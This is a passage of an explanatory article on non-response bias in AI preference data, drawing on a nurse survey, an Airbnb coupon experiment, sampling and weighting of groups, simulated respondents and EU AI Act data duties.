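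Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a survey of nurses that came close. The researchers wrote to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, and 27% and 39% replied. They then drew 1,300 of the non-respondents and got answers from 91% of them, using payments and, above all, a shorter questionnaire. These are some of the results for California:

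| | First respondents | Follow-up sample | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.0% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| White nurses | 71.4% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| "I feel used up at the end of the work day" (1 = never, 7 = most often) | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Hospital has desirable characteristics (1 = strongly agree, 4 = least agreement) | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The nurses who had not responded differed from respondents in sex and race but rated their hospitals the same. Demographic differences between respondents and non-respondents are therefore a poor guide to whether their opinions differ. The bias also varied by question and place. In Pennsylvania, non-respondents felt more burned out on average than respondents (3.37 against 3.24), while in California the two groups had the same average.

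The method loses precision because a few hundred people represent tens of thousands. If p is the original response rate and f is the fraction of non-respondents in the follow-up, the variance of the combined estimate is roughly

p² + p(1 − p)/f

times the variance of the first respondents' average. In California f was about 0.7%, which makes the standard error about five times as large. For the hospital ratings, which had no bias to remove, the researchers would have done better without the follow-up. For the share of men, the combined estimate had less than a third of the total error of the estimate from 28,000 respondents. Nobody could have known in advance which questions would need the correction.

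National statistical offices use versions of this design. Response rates have fallen for twenty years, according to Statistics Canada's *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, and following up everyone is expensive. The Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*). For the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau tried post and telephone first, then drew a subsample of the households that had still not replied, according to NORC, a US research organisation.

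### A follow-up of 10,000 conversations

Suppose users rate 2% of an assistant's 10,000 conversations, and 40% of those ratings are satisfactory. The company contacts a random sample of the users behind the other 9,800 conversations. Half of them answer, and 80% of those who answer are satisfied. Scaled up to all 10,000 conversations, the results look like this:

| | Conversations | Satisfactory |
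|---|---|---|
| Rated without a request | 200 | 80 |
| Unrated, user answers the follow-up | 4,900 | 3,920 |
| Unrated, user does not answer the follow-up | 4,900 | Unknown |

If the people who never answered resemble those who did, 7,920 conversations were satisfactory, or about 79%. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 4,000 to 8,900, or 40% to 89%. The voluntary ratings hardly affect either result because they cover only 2% of conversations. Their average of 40% is barely above the bottom of that range.

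Before the follow-up, the worst-case range ran from 0.8% to 98.8%. It is now 49 points wide because the users in 49% of conversations did not answer. Contacting more people would reduce only the sampling error, which is about 3 points with 1,000 contacted. A second attempt that reached half of the remaining people would halve the width of the range. If the follow-up had reached 91%, as in the nurses' survey, with the same 80% satisfied, the range would be 72% to 81%. A company with a fixed budget should therefore usually make repeated attempts to reach a small sample instead of sending one message to a large one.

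An assumption between these extremes may be easier to defend. If between 60% and 90% of the people who never answered are satisfied, the overall rate is between 69% and 84%. The company could look for evidence for such an assumption by comparing people who answered the first message with people who needed three messages. If satisfaction is lower among people who needed more reminders, it is probably lower still among those who never answered.

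The questionnaire should be short and should show people the conversation again, since few will remember it weeks later. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* also recommends short questionnaires for surveys whose non-respondents may differ from respondents in unrecorded ways.

### Paying guests to review on Airbnb

Companies often try to reach silent customers by paying them. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses a randomised test of this on Airbnb between April 2014 and May 2016, covering listings that had a booking but no reviews. If a guest had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent an email. For 328,266 listings the email offered a $25 coupon for a review, and for 326,602 others it was only a reminder.

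| | Reminder | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who left a review | 24.2% | 37.1% |
| Average rating (out of 5) | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| Five-star share of ratings | 62.9% | 58.0% |

The drop is only 0.07 stars because most guests who left reviews in the coupon group would have done so without the coupon. If the coupon did not change what those guests wrote, the reviews it added averaged about 4.3 stars, and 49% were five-star reviews. The guests who wrote the added reviews had not reviewed more harshly on earlier trips, so the lower ratings probably reflect less satisfying stays.

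Payment also affected which guests left reviews. Reviewed trips in the coupon group were shorter and cheaper, which suggests that the offer appealed mainly to guests for whom $25 mattered. Almost 63% of guests still wrote nothing, and their trips were more likely to have led to a complaint than the reviewed ones. The coupon reduced the bias from missing reviews, but many of the worst stays remained unreviewed.

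More reviews did not improve the market. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group got about 1% more bookings, but the stays were shorter, and neither total nights nor revenue changed detectably. Later guests at those listings spent 1.4% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, which suggests slightly worse matches. Fradkin and Holtz estimate that the programme cost about $250,000.

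They give several reasons for the weak effect. Most listings soon got a review from another guest anyway, so the typical first review came only six days earlier with the coupon. Airbnb showed no star rating until a listing had three, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star, which hid most of what one extra rating could add. A listing can also take only one booking a night. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) ran a related Airbnb experiment, *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, and found that hiding reviews until both guest and host had submitted theirs increased reviewing and lowered ratings without any payment. Hiding reviews this way did not reduce the problem of poor listings attracting guests either.

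An AI developer can learn more from how people responded to the coupon than from its effect on bookings, because a reward model trains on individual labels, whereas Airbnb's display would have averaged them. Still, a developer could easily repeat Airbnb's disappointing result by paying for better labels and then mixing them with far more voluntary ones. A collection programme succeeds if the assistant trained with the new labels helps more people.

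### Panels and people who don't use the service

Members of a paid panel skip few judgments, but the panel includes only people who sign up for paid studies. If they judge only prompts from active users, the data also miss the tasks of people who aren't active users.

A developer who wants both the judgments and the tasks of non-users could proceed as follows:

1. Draw addresses or telephone numbers at random, and offer interviews in person or by phone so that nobody needs an internet connection to take part.
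2. Before showing the assistant, ask each person what they needed help with in the past month.
3. Pick one of those tasks at random and let the person try it, with someone to help with typing or reading.
4. Ask whether the answer helped, and check later what came of it, such as whether an office accepted the form.
5. Record who refused and, where possible, why.

The interviewer asks about tasks first because people who have seen a demonstration tend to think of tasks like the one they saw. Choosing a task at random stops them from picking whatever they think a computer does well. But because the interviewer helps, the trials may show the assistant to be far more useful than it would be to the same person alone. Running half of the trials without help would measure the difference.

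Such interviews are too slow to supply hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so they are better suited to testing an assistant and finding out which kinds of task its data lack. If several people bring letters about housing benefit and the training data contain almost none, the developer can pay people with experience of the benefit system to write and judge more examples.

### Choosing the target population

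Whether an assistant serves people well depends on which people the developer counts. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on or related to representing diverse preferences in language models. Only 29 both stated what the model should do with disagreement and tied it to a measured population, country or group. The others include work on roles, online communities and invented personas that may not have aimed to represent a measured population.

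| Target population | List to sample from | People it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | Active accounts | People who left or never joined |
| Everyone who has tried the service | All accounts, including dormant ones | People who never joined |
| Adults in the countries served | Addresses or telephone numbers | Children, people without a home or phone |
| Everyone affected by the answers | No single list | Depends on how the developer finds them |

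Suppose half of all adults use an assistant and 80% of those users find it helpful, while a trial with the other half finds that it would help 50% of them. The share helped is then 80% among current users and 65% among all adults. Both figures are correct, but a company that advertises the assistant for everyone and reports only the 80% leaves out half the people it claims to serve. A tool for professional programmers, however, doesn't need to be evaluated on all adults.

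### An order of work for a preference-data team

Frik and colleagues note that no official standard exists for collecting users' feedback on generative AI. The studies of health records, recommendations and surveys suggest the following order:

1. **Name the target population and the need.** "Adults in Brazil who need help with official letters, and whether the letter was dealt with" is specific enough to check. "User satisfaction" is not.
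2. **Log who was eligible, who saw the answer and who saw a request for feedback.** Keep each as a separate field, and never store a missing rating as a negative one.
3. **Compare response rates** by task, language, device, length of membership and whatever else the records contain. A difference shows where to look for bias, though equal rates don't rule it out.
4. **Obtain an independent measure on a random sample**, including conversations that nobody rated. Use a follow-up, an expert's check or a later outcome.
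5. **Weight the existing labels where overlap holds**, and test the result against the independent measure before using it.
6. **Collect new data where overlap fails.** Groups and tasks with no labels need recruitment.
7. **Report the remaining uncertainty by group**, with the assumptions behind each estimate.

The independent measure comes before the weighting because the team needs it to check the weights. It may also save work, because if the random sample agrees with the voluntary ratings, the team has little reason to build a complicated correction for that question.

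Reporting by group matters even when the central estimates agree. Suppose 70% of experienced users and 30% of new users answer a follow-up, and 80% of those who answer in each group are satisfied. The worst-case range for satisfaction is then 56% to 86% among all experienced users and 24% to 94% among all new users. A dashboard showing 80% for both would hide how little the company knows about its new users.

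### Equal weight or priority to greater need

The simplest rule counts every person equally. It needs no judgment about whose problems matter more and gives no advantage to people who campaign. Critics can reply that a wrong answer does more harm to someone with no doctor or lawyer to ask, so equal weights undervalue the people who depend most on the assistant.

Ding and colleagues prove a result that supports part of this objection. A developer who buys labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group below an acceptable minimum, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. This happens if labels for another group bring slightly larger gains, because the developer keeps buying those. If the groups don't overlap and the budget can meet all the minimums, some set of group weights will meet them. They also prove that, under certain conditions, giving strong enough priority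 to the worst-represented individuals makes the group weights irrelevant, so a developer can't fully apply both kinds of priority.

To give priority to need, a developer must first measure it. If the measure is past spending or the number of complaints, priority goes to people who already had access. A minimum standard for each group is easier to defend, because the developer can measure whether the assistant works for that group without ranking whose needs are greatest.

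Separating sampling from weighting resolves part of the dispute. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and the budget covers 500 answers. A proportional sample includes 25 people from the group, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points for them. Collecting half the answers from the group cuts this to 6 points. The developer can then weight the answers back to the true 5% so that everyone still counts equally in the overall figure. The margin of error for that figure rises only from 4.4 to 5.9 points. Extra sampling of small or poorly understood groups is therefore worth doing under either view. The remaining disagreement is about how to choose between two versions of an assistant when one is better on average and the other is better for people in greater need.

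### Simulated respondents or real ones

Language models can simulate missing respondents at very little cost. Simulation avoids refusals, and a developer can specify a respondent of any age, country or occupation. Real panels are also imperfect, as the inconsistent ratings in PRISM showed. Simulation is a sensible way to try out a questionnaire or guess which comparisons people will disagree about.

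An invented persona is a poor substitute for the people a dataset leaves out. A model learns about a group from text by or about its members, and the people with the least access to online services have probably written less of that text. The model's errors are therefore likely to be largest where the developer has no human answers to check them against. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating such a persona as equivalent to a measured population, and the poor AI predictions in the OpinionQA test support their warning.

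Simulated and real answers work better together. Ding and colleagues used the human labels they had bought to correct the AI labels for the remaining comparisons. The correction made little difference to average accuracy but improved accuracy for the people whom the model predicted worst. A developer who wants to simulate a group should first collect real answers from a random sample of that group, and keep collecting them as the model and the group change.

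### Sensitive attributes and privacy

A company can't compare response rates for disabled and non-disabled users unless it knows who is disabled. But asking can distort the sample, because people who worry about privacy may refuse or leave, and a leaked list of users' health conditions or religions could do serious harm. Many useful comparisons don't need such data. Company records often already include language, device, account type and time since joining, and a survey can ask about income and education without collecting data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity, health and political opinions.

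When those categories are necessary, it is better to collect them from a small follow-up sample than in every user's account. Participants can answer voluntarily, and the company can store the answers apart from their names. But a sample of a few hundred people is too small for comparisons between many small groups.

The EU's AI Act now permits this kind of work under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and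 models under the same conditions, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

The ban on access by other parties protects respondents but may make it harder for outside researchers to repeat an audit. Under the deletion rule, a company that checks for bias every year may have to collect a new sample each time. During drafting, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only when strictly necessary and clearly limiting its scope, according to the National Law Review.

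### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the act imposes duties only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or eligibility for public benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must examine the data for bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must take appropriate measures against any such bias and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must also be "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

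The rule about assumptions best fits a training target that records access. A hospital dataset could include every group in its correct proportion and still use spending as a label for illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes experiments that removed members of disadvantaged groups from training data or changed their positive labels to negative, then tested models on unaltered data. Removing people caused less discrimination than people commonly suppose, while biased labels could be far more damaging when other features revealed group membership. That finding may not carry over to AI assistants, where leaving people out also leaves out their tasks. The paper also points out that the law doesn't define how to detect bias, so a provider could formally comply with a check that never tests whether the label is accurate.

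These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The permission to process sensitive data already applies, so providers have time to examine their data before the duties begin.

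A general-purpose chat assistant does not become high-risk just because some people ask it about benefits or medicine. Article 10 would apply if a provider offered a system built on the assistant for deciding who receives a benefit. For most preference data from chat assistants, then, the act lets a company decide whether to investigate whose needs are missing.
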